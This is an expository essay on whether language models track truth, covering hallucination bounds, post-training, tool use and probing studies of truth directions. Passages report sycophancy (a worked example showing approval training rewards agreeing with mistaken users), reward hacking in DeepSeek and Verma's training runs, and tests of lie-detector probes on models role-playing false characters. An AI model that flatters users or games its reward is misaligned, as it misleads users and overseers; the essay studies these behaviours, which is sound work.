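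This limit applies to the older result too. Only hidden states that affect future text matter for prediction. If two arrangements of the world would lead people to write the same things with the same probabilities, even a perfect predictor does not need to distinguish them. If a text depends on the facts only through what its writer thinks, a predictor needs to track the writer's opinion and can use the facts as evidence of it.

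### Why accurate prediction produces confident errors

A base model would still produce falsehoods even if every text it was trained on were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

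The worked example helps to explain such errors in a base model. Obituaries and biographies follow "was born on" with a date. A model that has not learned someone's birthday minimises its expected loss by giving each day of the year a probability of about 1/365. Putting much of the probability on "I don't know" would increase its loss, because obituaries hardly ever say that. Sampling from this distribution produces a particular date in the flat, factual style of an obituary. The sentence sounds confident, but the model gave that date a probability of less than 0.3%.

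Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors by comparing the task of generating statements with the task of classifying them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous. In an imaginary test, half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. The model's verdict on a statement is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then, for any base model trained on valid text,

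error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The error rate is the proportion of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution. The researchers show that if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would lower the log loss. Training should therefore keep δ small in any model that can make this adjustment.

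In the version of the bound for questions, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the statements in the test, at least 19% of its answers must be wrong.

For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the proportion of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no comparable statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic.

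A model that always answered "I don't know", or answered only from a fixed list of facts, would avoid these errors but would be a poor predictor of what people write. For a base model, calibration about text can conflict with asserting only what is true, and log loss favours calibration.

The inequality also implies that a calibrated model that generates few falsehoods must give true and false statements different probabilities, which supports the idea that truth is a means to prediction. For example, if such a model gets only 2% of birthdays wrong, it can misclassify at most about 1.3% of the statements in the test. But the classifier is just a threshold on the model's output, and the theorem does not show how the model computes that output. The theorem also assumes that all the training text is valid, so it cannot distinguish a model that tracks the truth from one that tracks the claims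 in its training text.

### TruthfulQA and later tests

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which many people give the same false answer, such as whether blood type affects personality. They found that language models repeated these falsehoods and that larger models were generally less truthful. This is unsurprising for models trained to minimize log loss, because a better predictor gives a mistake a higher probability where most writers make it.

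Joshi and colleagues report that in a 2022 follow-up, truthfulness rose again in models beyond a certain size. Perhaps the largest models were better at recognising which kind of writer would discuss such a question carefully, though we can't infer this from the size trend alone.

Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test Alpaca, a model further trained to follow instructions. Human judges rated 32% of its answers as truthful. After the researchers trained it on true answers to other questions in the set, the figure rose to 58%, although those answers contained almost nothing that would help with the test questions. One explanation is that Alpaca already had many of the true answers but had been imitating people who get them wrong. But Joshi and colleagues point out that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often correct, so part of the improvement may come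 from learning to disagree.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest for this debate. Its best-known results concern models that are several generations old, and its questions have been public for five years, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. A more recent study, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), followed OLMo 3 models through pretraining, using copies that their developers saved at many stages and released. Each prompt began with correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge a claim whose truth value is surprising, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

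The rules "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true" give different answers only on the surprising claims. The researchers found that the models switched back and forth between the two rules, sometimes from one saved copy to the next and even late in pretraining, rather than moving steadily from the second to the first. Larger models generally did better on the tests, but they showed the same instability on harder tasks.

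Over the same period, the models' log loss and their scores on standard tests looked stable. Saved copies predicted text about equally well overall whichever rule they followed, so training to reduce the loss can have done little to favour the true rule on prompts like these. Wen and colleagues suggest that mechanisms which generalise well compete for limited capacity with shallower ones that the model learned earlier, and that the most recent batch of training text may determine which prevails. A copy that answers according to what sounds true may still contain the information that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, since the test shows only that the copy did not use that information in answering.

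## Do later training and the use of tools change the argument?

Most people never use a base model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes post-training as a central phase in making current systems, often with several stages. If some of those stages reward true answers, the second step of the sequence-prediction objection fails for the finished model, because success no longer depends only on which words people write.

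### What each kind of training rewards

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training models on one or a few graphics processors, divides post-training into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches form; preference tuning, which teaches taste; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which teaches judgement.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with suitable responses and train the model to predict the responses. The penalty is normally still log loss, so a response that wrongly put Burundi north of Rwanda would shape the model just as a correct one would. The objective doesn't include truth or approval, but either can affect which examples developers choose, for instance if they keep only the solutions that reach the right answer.

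Preference tuning trains a language model to produce responses that raters approve of. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This training rewards truth only as far as raters want it and can recognise it. Raters can also be language models. For the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its language models had compared.

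Truth enters more directly when a program checks the answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model without any supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero produced 16 responses to each question. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a known one, and for programming problems it ran the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. The training method then compared each response with the others in its group:

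advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, the rest score 0, and all have the right format. The correct responses have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. Over the training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

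The objective still relies on an answer key to determine what is true, so a mistake in the key would reward a false answer. It also scores only the final answer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports evidence that the validity of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer is correct. Some models did better after training on nonsensical reasoning.

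If all 16 responses are wrong, none of them does better than the rest, and the model learns nothing about the answer. This kind of training therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's abilities but does not expand them. If so, much of R1-Zero's ability to find true answers came from predicting text, which supports the reply that truth can be a means to prediction. *DeepSeek-R1* gives more weight to behavior that appeared during reinforcement learning, such as longer reasoning in which the model checks its work and tries another approach. The two accounts may be compatible, since a model could combine old abilities in new ways.

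Answers in most subjects are harder to check than answers in competition mathematics. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied medical, legal and financial tasks, for which a language model has to grade the responses, in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Graders' levels of agreement did not consistently predict which one would produce the best-trained model. Cheap graders gave results only 1 to 3 points below the best on average. This suggests that training can tolerate many errors in the reward, but in these fields the reward is another model's judgement of what is correct.

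### Boris Frump

Shanahan considered fine-tuning in his original paper and thought it changed little. He imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and the other half detests. Given "Boris Frump is a", a base model might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or a crude insult. After RLHF with raters who favour neutrality, it might continue with "a well-known politician".

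Shanahan holds that neither continuation is the model's opinion of Frump. A user who prompts the base model is in effect asking which words are likely to come next, and fine-tuning adds the condition that users and raters would approve of those words. He says the fine-tuned model is still a model of the distribution of words in human language, only slightly skewed, and that adding many texts by raters to the original training data could have the same effect.

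He also imagines the reverse, a model trained from scratch by raters alone. At first the raters see only random tokens. Occasionally a fragment such as "the cat" turns up by chance and they reward it, so it appears more often, and eventually phrases and sentences follow. With an enormous number of raters and an extremely long time, the model would develop abilities comparable to an ordinary language model's. This is why he gives the finished model more weight than its training.

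His reformulation gives a different result for R1-Zero. Someone who gives that model a mathematics problem is in effect asking which words *that lead to the correct answer* are likely to come next. No false answer to this question is a good one, whereas "Burundi" can be a good answer to a question about likely words even if Burundi is somewhere else. One could still describe the model as predicting a body of text enlarged with solutions, but somebody would have to check those solutions before adding them, so the truth would partly determine the text.

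This is a smaller problem for Shanahan than it may seem, because he had already exempted logic from his objection, and most mathematics is similar. A model rewarded for correct sums could be entirely sensitive to truth in arithmetic and still have no way to find out anything about central Africa.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski and colleagues think later training makes a larger difference, because it changes what a model is for. They rely on an influential view that a thing's function is what it was designed to do.

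Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and made moulds to make it a better toy. Its function changed because people both used it differently and redesigned it for that use. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the philosophers find little evidence that the company altered the basic product to lubricate better. On their account, its function is still only to displace water, however well it lubricates.

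They use the same test to explain why a language model is more than a device for multiplying numbers. Pretraining adjusts the multiplications to predict words, so predicting words becomes the model's function. Fine-tuning and RLHF then adjust the model to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes, so these become its functions too.

Shanahan's imaginary chatbot BOT resembles WD-40 because its developers put a base model to a new use by writing a script for it, without changing its weights. R1-Zero resembles Play-Doh because DeepSeek changed its weights according to whether its answers were correct. On this account, it is therefore false that all R1-Zero does is predict sequences, even though it still outputs a probability for each token.

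A pocket calculator has the function of giving correct answers, but it has no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues give satisfied users and an agreeable tone as examples of what RLHF rewards, and these have even less to do with belief than correct answers do. Their argument removes one reason to deny that language models have beliefs, but it doesn't give a reason to think that they do.

Shanahan's raters also raise a difficulty for this account. If they produced a model with exactly the same weights as one trained on text, the two models would respond identically to every prompt. Yet the account would give them different functions, approval for one and prediction for the other. A defender of teleosemantics can accept this, because teleosemantics holds that content depends on history. A functionalist is more likely to side with Shanahan and ask what the weights do now.

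Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take the historical approach further. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They argue that when raters follow a norm of truthfulness, how well the responses match reality partly drives training, and the model acquires the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements. A false statement then fails to fulfil the model's own function. The model can have this function without being accurate, just as prey animals have the function of detecting predators even though many of their alarms are false.

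Their argument works better for training against an answer key than for training on human ratings. A reward model predicts which response people will prefer, so a false statement that every rater believes counts as a success in training. Where raters' judgments always matched the facts, it is unclear whether the resulting function is to state facts or to state what raters accept.

### Agreeing with the user

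The answers people approve of are not always true. Sycophancy is the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. Training on approval can reward sycophancy even when most raters are well informed.

Suppose that each rater mentions her own view in the prompt and is right 80% of the time. She approves of a response that matches her view, unless she is mistaken and discovers the mistake, in which case she approves of the true answer. Suppose she discovers a quarter of her mistakes. A model that always gives the true answer wins approval with probability

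0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

and a model that always agrees with her wins it with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95

Agreeing with raters earns a model more approval than giving the true answer, unless the raters discover at least half of their own mistakes. A model that agrees also needs no information about the subject, because the rater's view is in the prompt. If the prompt left out her view, the true answer would be the best guess at what she thinks, and truth would again be a means to approval. So the same raters can reward a model for tracking the truth on some prompts and for ignoring it on others.

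DeepSeek measured a mild conflict between correctness and what people like, which in this case was readability rather than flattery. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For the later R1 model, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly reduced performance. The company was more worried about the reward models used to represent people's preferences. It used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

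Rewards computed by a program have the same weakness if they measure the wrong thing. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. So a rising reward is not evidence that a model tracks the truth better, even when its developers intended the reward to measure that.

A sycophantic answer is also weak evidence that the model isn't tracking the truth. The model could track the correct answer and still give the user's answer, as a base model can when it repeats a popular mistake.

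### Search, code and action

Post-training changes what a model is rewarded for, but it does not let the model check anything after training. Tools are more relevant to Shanahan's strongest reason for denying that models have beliefs, which is their lack of access to reality. Software can treat part of a model's output as an instruction to search the web or run a program, then add the result to the text the model reads next. As Lin notes, this changes the system without changing the predictor.

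If a user claims that the Angels traded Mike Trout this morning, a system with a search tool can look up the team's roster. Lin cites a test called FreshQA, on which adding retrieved text improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, now an old model, by 32.6% to 49.0%. A web page is more text by people, and it may be wrong, but the atlas Bob consults may be wrong too. Running code is a check that depends less on what anyone has written. A system that has called 1,001 prime can run a short program and find that it equals 7 × 11 × 13.

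Shanahan discussed a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and corrects its model to match. He allowed that this makes it more compelling to speak of the whole system's beliefs, but he still advised caution. He argued that when Alice confirms a fact on Wikipedia, she does more than update a model of word sequences in her head, because she is a language-using animal who shares a world with other speakers. This objection is separate from the one about lack of access. A system could pass every test of whether it can find things out and revise its answers without becoming an animal, so anyone who relies on this objection has to explain why belief requires being one.

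He was also cautious about models that describe images. A model that calls a picture "a dog" may be responding to a kennel that often appears beside dogs. He thought talk of belief would be less problematic if a system made guesses about an image, checked them, and was then trained not to repeat the false ones.

A body is not sufficient either, even though a robot could go and look into the pot across the room. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model suggests steps for a household robot, such as finding a sponge. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which steps are possible, and the system picks the step with the best combination of usefulness and feasibility. Shanahan objects that the model learned language from text alone and uses very little of it in the robot. Mollo and Millière point out that nobody trained the model on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the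 body did nothing to connect the model's words with the world. They contrast SayCan with an agent in a three-dimensional virtual room that was told "This is a dax", then had to pick up the dax and was rewarded if it did.

By that standard, recent search agents do better than SayCan. Developers now train models to search and then reward them for the correctness of the final answer, so the training depends on how the model uses what it finds. This does not ensure that the model checks its claims sensibly. Verma found that a search agent made excessive tool calls when its reward did not cover its behaviour. Shanahan requires that a believer update its beliefs *appropriately*, and a system would not meet that condition if it searched constantly but repeated its first answer, or if it copied whatever page it found. A better test would be to give the system reliable and unreliable pages that disagree,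 and check whether it revises its answer only when it has good reason to.

### The model or the system

Suppose an assistant looks up the roster, finds that Trout has moved, and saves this in a file that the software adds to later conversations. The next day it names his new team. If someone deletes the file, the model answers "Angels" again. The system as a whole kept the new information and used it, and a dispositionalist would say that a person who did this had changed her mind. But the model's weights did not change, so the revised belief, if it is one, belongs to the system.

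The division is not always so clear. In SayCan, the sensor module detects whether there is a sponge, and the language model suggests the same steps either way. If anything believes a sponge is within reach, it is the robot and not the language model. But a search result passes through the language model as text. While the assistant is using the roster, the state that responds to the evidence and guides the answer is therefore in the model's activations, even though the rest of the system was needed to obtain the evidence.

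## What has been found inside trained models?

Shanahan claims that no language model's mechanisms can be sensitive to truth, so one clear counterexample would refute him. Shai and colleagues found that small transformers can track the hidden states of the process that generates their training text. Researchers use probes and causal interventions to test whether a model tracks the truth of a sentence.

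### Probes and interventions

To train a truth probe, researchers run statements labelled true or false through a language model and record the activations at the end of each one. They adjust the probe's weights so that it predicts the labels from these activations alone, then test it on new statements, ideally about different topics.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the total is high enough. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

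A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses that information. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can predict prices well by reversing his advice, but her predictions are not his beliefs, because he trades on his own predictions. They adopt three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023. An internal state represents a property only if the state carries information about the property, the model uses the state to do its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

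A powerful probe may also compute information that the network itself has not computed. Anyone with a list of the moves in a chess game can work out the position, so a powerful enough probe might do the same from activations that only store the moves. Researchers therefore check that the same kind of probe does much worse on an untrained network.

Interventions test whether the model uses the information. While the model processes a text, researchers alter its activations so that the probe gives a different reading, without changing the text or the weights. If the output changes to match the new reading, that is evidence that the model was using the information.

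### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, and these can change many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4 or H6. The model received no rules, no picture of a board and no information about which squares were neighbours. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. The researchers also trained a model without any of the games that open with C5, about a quarter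 of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not simply have memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20%. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the model encodes discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so no consistent direction corresponds to "black". Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" could read the board. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong property.

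To test whether the model used this internal board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for instance from white to black. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because later layers partly undid it. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves that were predicted and legal moves that were missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, while the model's original predictions averaged 2.68 when scored against the same edited boards. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model had never seen a game that reached these positions, so it can't have memorised which moves follow them.

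*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* takes these interventions as confirmation that the internal board plays a causal role in the model's predictions. The board also seems to meet Harding's three conditions, since after an edit it misrepresents the game played. So training a model only to predict the next token can produce a state that varies with facts the tokens never mention, and the model can use that state to predict.

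But Othello-GPT had an easier task than a language model. Every game in its training data was legal, and the moves determine the board position, so nothing in the data corresponds to a writer who is mistaken or lying. It also had little to learn apart from the game.

Models trained on ordinary text contain some comparable information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2, a later model from Meta. Decoding alone meets only the first of Harding's conditions. Also, a representation of where Paris is differs from one that marks a sentence about Paris as true or false.

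### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes on LLaMA 30b. They repeated an experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes on statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. In the model's last layer, a probe trained on topics such as animals, cities and companies correctly classified 83% of statements about science.

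Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the scientific statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 41%, and to 37% in two slightly earlier layers. Random guessing would score 50%. A probe that ignored negation would score about 17%, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right before. So the probe was responding to something that often accompanies truth in simple positive sentences, and negation only partly reversed its response. After they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy still reached only 53% to 60%, depending on the layer.

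They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. The probe receives pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and gives them the numbers p₊ and p₋. Training reduces this penalty:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term is lowest when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should, and the second pushes one of the numbers towards zero. Burns and colleagues hoped that this would identify which statement the model itself judged to be true, and they reported accuracies that were often above 80%.

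Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes on LLaMA 30b were 50% to 57% accurate, although the penalty was close to zero. A probe can reduce the penalty to zero by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. In the last layer, sentences without "not" averaged 0.97 and sentences with it averaged 0.04, so the probe had found grammar instead of truth. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, but this did not work on these sentences.

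These results show that a probe's high score on familiar sentences is poor evidence that LLaMA 30b represents truth, but they do not show that it lacks such a representation. Similarly, the failure of linear probes for "black" did not show that Othello-GPT lacked a representation of the board.

### "True" and "commonly believed"

Even a probe that handled negation might be tracking something other than truth. To train one, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and most such statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify and in textbooks. A probe for any of these properties would score almost as well as a probe for truth. If some labels are wrong because the researchers share a popular mistake, a probe for common belief could do better. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses,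 which many people believe but isn't clearly true.

Requiring coherent probabilities does not guarantee that a probe tracks truth, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" could also meet that requirement. The probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, is 1.

The calculations about popular writers and experts showed that log loss can reward either property. We therefore can't tell which one training produced from a probe's success on uncontroversial statements.

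### Better evidence for truth directions

Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", as well as negations and statements joined by "and" or "or".

The researchers first looked for activations that affect whether the model labels a statement true or false. One prompt gave two examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Another replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the statement true. They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". As expected, activations at the city's name and at the end of the prompt affected the answer. So did a group at the end of the statement and its full stop, where information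 about the whole sentence is available.

Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two sets of statements have little in common except that each contains both true and false ones.

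The direction also tracks something other than how likely the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-weight model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though that would make the sentence false. Among negated statements, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for those about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish words. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some of these statements.

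They then added the truth direction to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured the effect as

(score after the change − original score) ÷ (score of the opposite kind of statement − original score)

The score is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose that false statements average −0.6 and true ones 0.6. If the change raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the effect is the rise of 1.02 divided by the original gap of 1.2, or 0.85. The best direction for the 13-billion-weight model came from statements about cities and their negations. When tested on statements about Spanish words, it had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones, so it affected the model's answers on a subject it did not come from.

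This is strong evidence against the claim that nothing inside a language model varies with whether a sentence is true, but it has two weaknesses. Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". They also could not explain why a direction for likely text, which was bad at classifying statements, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. An intervention can therefore change the model's output as intended even when its direction isn't a good measure of truth.

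### Why negation caused trouble

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the earlier failures with a second direction. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

average for the topic + t × G + t × p × P

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both positive and negated statements. P points from false to true for positive statements and from true to false for negated ones.

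A probe trained only on positive statements can't separate G from P, so it finds roughly G + P. Along that direction, the gap between true and false positive statements is proportional to |G + P|², where the bars stand for length. For negated statements, the gap is proportional to |G|² − |P|². If P is longer than G, this gap is negative, and the probe will tend to rate false negations above true ones. This could explain the score of 41%, although Bürger and colleagues did not study LLaMA 30b.

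After Bürger and colleagues separated the two directions in a version of LLaMA3-8B, G had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true statement would score higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. G also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", neither of which they had used to find it. They found a similar pair of directions in models from several companies.

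Most of these models had gone through post-training, which often rewards truthful answers. But the base model of LLaMA3-8B had a similar pair of directions, and Shanahan's claim was about base models. Learning to predict text seems to have been enough to produce the general direction, though that direction might track common belief rather than truth.

### A truth direction forming during training

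Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on two-claim texts, 99% of them truthful, like those in their calculation, and watched a truth direction form.

The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. At that point it predicted the true answer for the second claim even when the first was false. A linear probe could not tell true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the true answer after a false claim, which lowered its loss. No truth direction appeared in runs where every text was true.

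The order of these events supports the view that training can lead a model to track truth as a means of predicting text. The model first learned the facts, which helped it predict nearly every text. It later learned to check whether a text agreed with them, which helped only because some texts were unreliable. A simplified version of the model does this by comparing the answer in the text with the one it has memorised. If they match, parts of the activation vector cancel out, which makes it shorter. A later step rescales all activation vectors to the same length, which enlarges what remains of the shorter ones and makes the prediction more confident.

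But "true" in these texts just means the answer that appears most often for a given subject, so the experiment shows a model checking claims against the majority view in its training data.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested LLaMA3-8B on facts about the languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.6 times as probable after two true statements as after two false ones. When they shifted the activations along the truth direction, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false statements. So this model, trained on ordinary text, also appears to use something like a truth direction to predict. They do not expect LLaMA3-8B to compute the direction exactly as their small model did.

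### Playing a conspiracy theorist

An assistant normally says no when asked whether the Moon landing was staged on a film set, but it may say yes if its instructions begin "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". If the truth direction follows what the current character would assert, it should mark the true answer as false when the assistant has those instructions.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on three models playing 15 characters, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. At first, each true answer followed the usual instructions and each false answer followed the character's. Most probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but a probe could succeed here just by detecting which instructions came before the answer. The researchers therefore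 placed both answers after the character's instructions. A probe that reads the activations after asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A probe based on the methods of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, adapted to conversations, fell only from 0.90 to 0.89.

That probe had a different weakness. In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the required brackets, "[11]". On questions like this, the probe's AUROC was 0.11, so it nearly always gave the wrong answer the higher score. It was apparently tracking whether the answer followed the instructions, which usually correlates with truth in a helpful assistant's answers. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests.

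Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including examples where the instructions required a false answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.98 whether the two answers followed different instructions or the same ones. It also passed all three additional tests, although its training data were designed with those problems in mind. Its success on the characters is better evidence, because they were not in its training data. This suggests that a model can keep information about the true answer while producing a character's false one, as we would expect if the truth helps to predict both reliable and unreliable speakers.

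But the researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly. The probe could therefore be tracking what the assistant would say, which is always true for these questions. Being able to read the information with a probe also doesn't show that the model used it to play the character. Von Klinski and colleagues also expect researchers to find more properties that probes can pick up instead of truth.

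### Over a long conversation

Role-play by instruction is brief. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), including Shanahan, tracked a truth direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B through longer exchanges.

In the researchers' first test, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the real answers. After a few exchanges, the direction had reversed, and false answers to basic science questions scored higher than true ones. The researchers suspected that the direction had been tracking which answer the model should give. They trained a new probe on the same questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to rely on something that stayed the same in both.

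This probe also reversed, but only on certain questions. In one conversation, the assistant makes increasingly strange claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By then, the probe rated false answers about chakras above true ones, while its readings for general science questions had barely changed. Without the conversation, the model answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly. After the conversation, it got none of them right, but its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

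The reversal happened even though Gemma did not produce the strange claims itself, since the researchers replayed a script that a different model had written. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. The readings hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit role-playing better than a change in the model's beliefs.

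The contrast with von Klinski and colleagues is puzzling, because both groups trained their probes on deliberately false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single answers, so the length of the conversations may explain the difference, or one probe may have been better. Lampinen and colleagues also could not verify that the model uses the states they measured.

Since a text depends on what its writer thinks, the probes may have found a state that marks what the current speaker treats as true. If so, this state usually tracks the truth but follows the speaker's view where the two differ. It would still be a counterexample to the strong claim that nothing inside a model varies with truth, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model has a single, stable set of beliefs.

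### Predicting well without a good map

Learning to predict does not always produce a coherent picture of the world, even when one would improve the predictions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, written out as sequences of turns. This world is also simple and known, because every ride follows the actual streets.

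The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by each model's output and found that it bore little resemblance to Manhattan. When they forced a model off its route, it often failed to find a valid way to the destination, whereas a driver with a good map could plan a new route from wherever she was.

This does not contradict the results for Othello-GPT, because training can produce an accurate model of one world and a poor model of another. But it undermines the inference from accurate predictions to an accurate model of whatever produced the data. A model may learn patterns that work on almost all ordinary rides without combining them into a consistent whole, and training on ordinary rides does little to correct this.

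*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examines the taxi model and disputes what the reconstructed map shows. The model might contain a faulty map, or it might contain a good map but have faulty mechanisms for tracking its position and using the map to choose a turn. Either problem would produce bad routes, and a map drawn from the model's output cannot show which one is responsible. The paper recommends studying how a model represents its surroundings, tracks its position and uses this information, instead of looking for one complete map in one layer.

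The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares several objectives on Manhattan routes from the same research. One trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The reconstructed map was visibly closer to the real one than with ordinary next-token training, and the model performed better when random legal turns replaced 75% of its choices. So at least part of the problem was that next-token training failed to produce a map that a transformer could learn, even though an accurate map was a means to better prediction.

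## Are a model's internal states about the world or only about text?

A state inside a language model can vary with the facts and help the model predict, yet be only about text. Shanahan held that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word differs from knowing where Burundi is, and the experiments on truth directions do not fully answer him. A critic could accept all the results and still say that the states are about patterns in text, and that they match the facts only because what people write is usually true.

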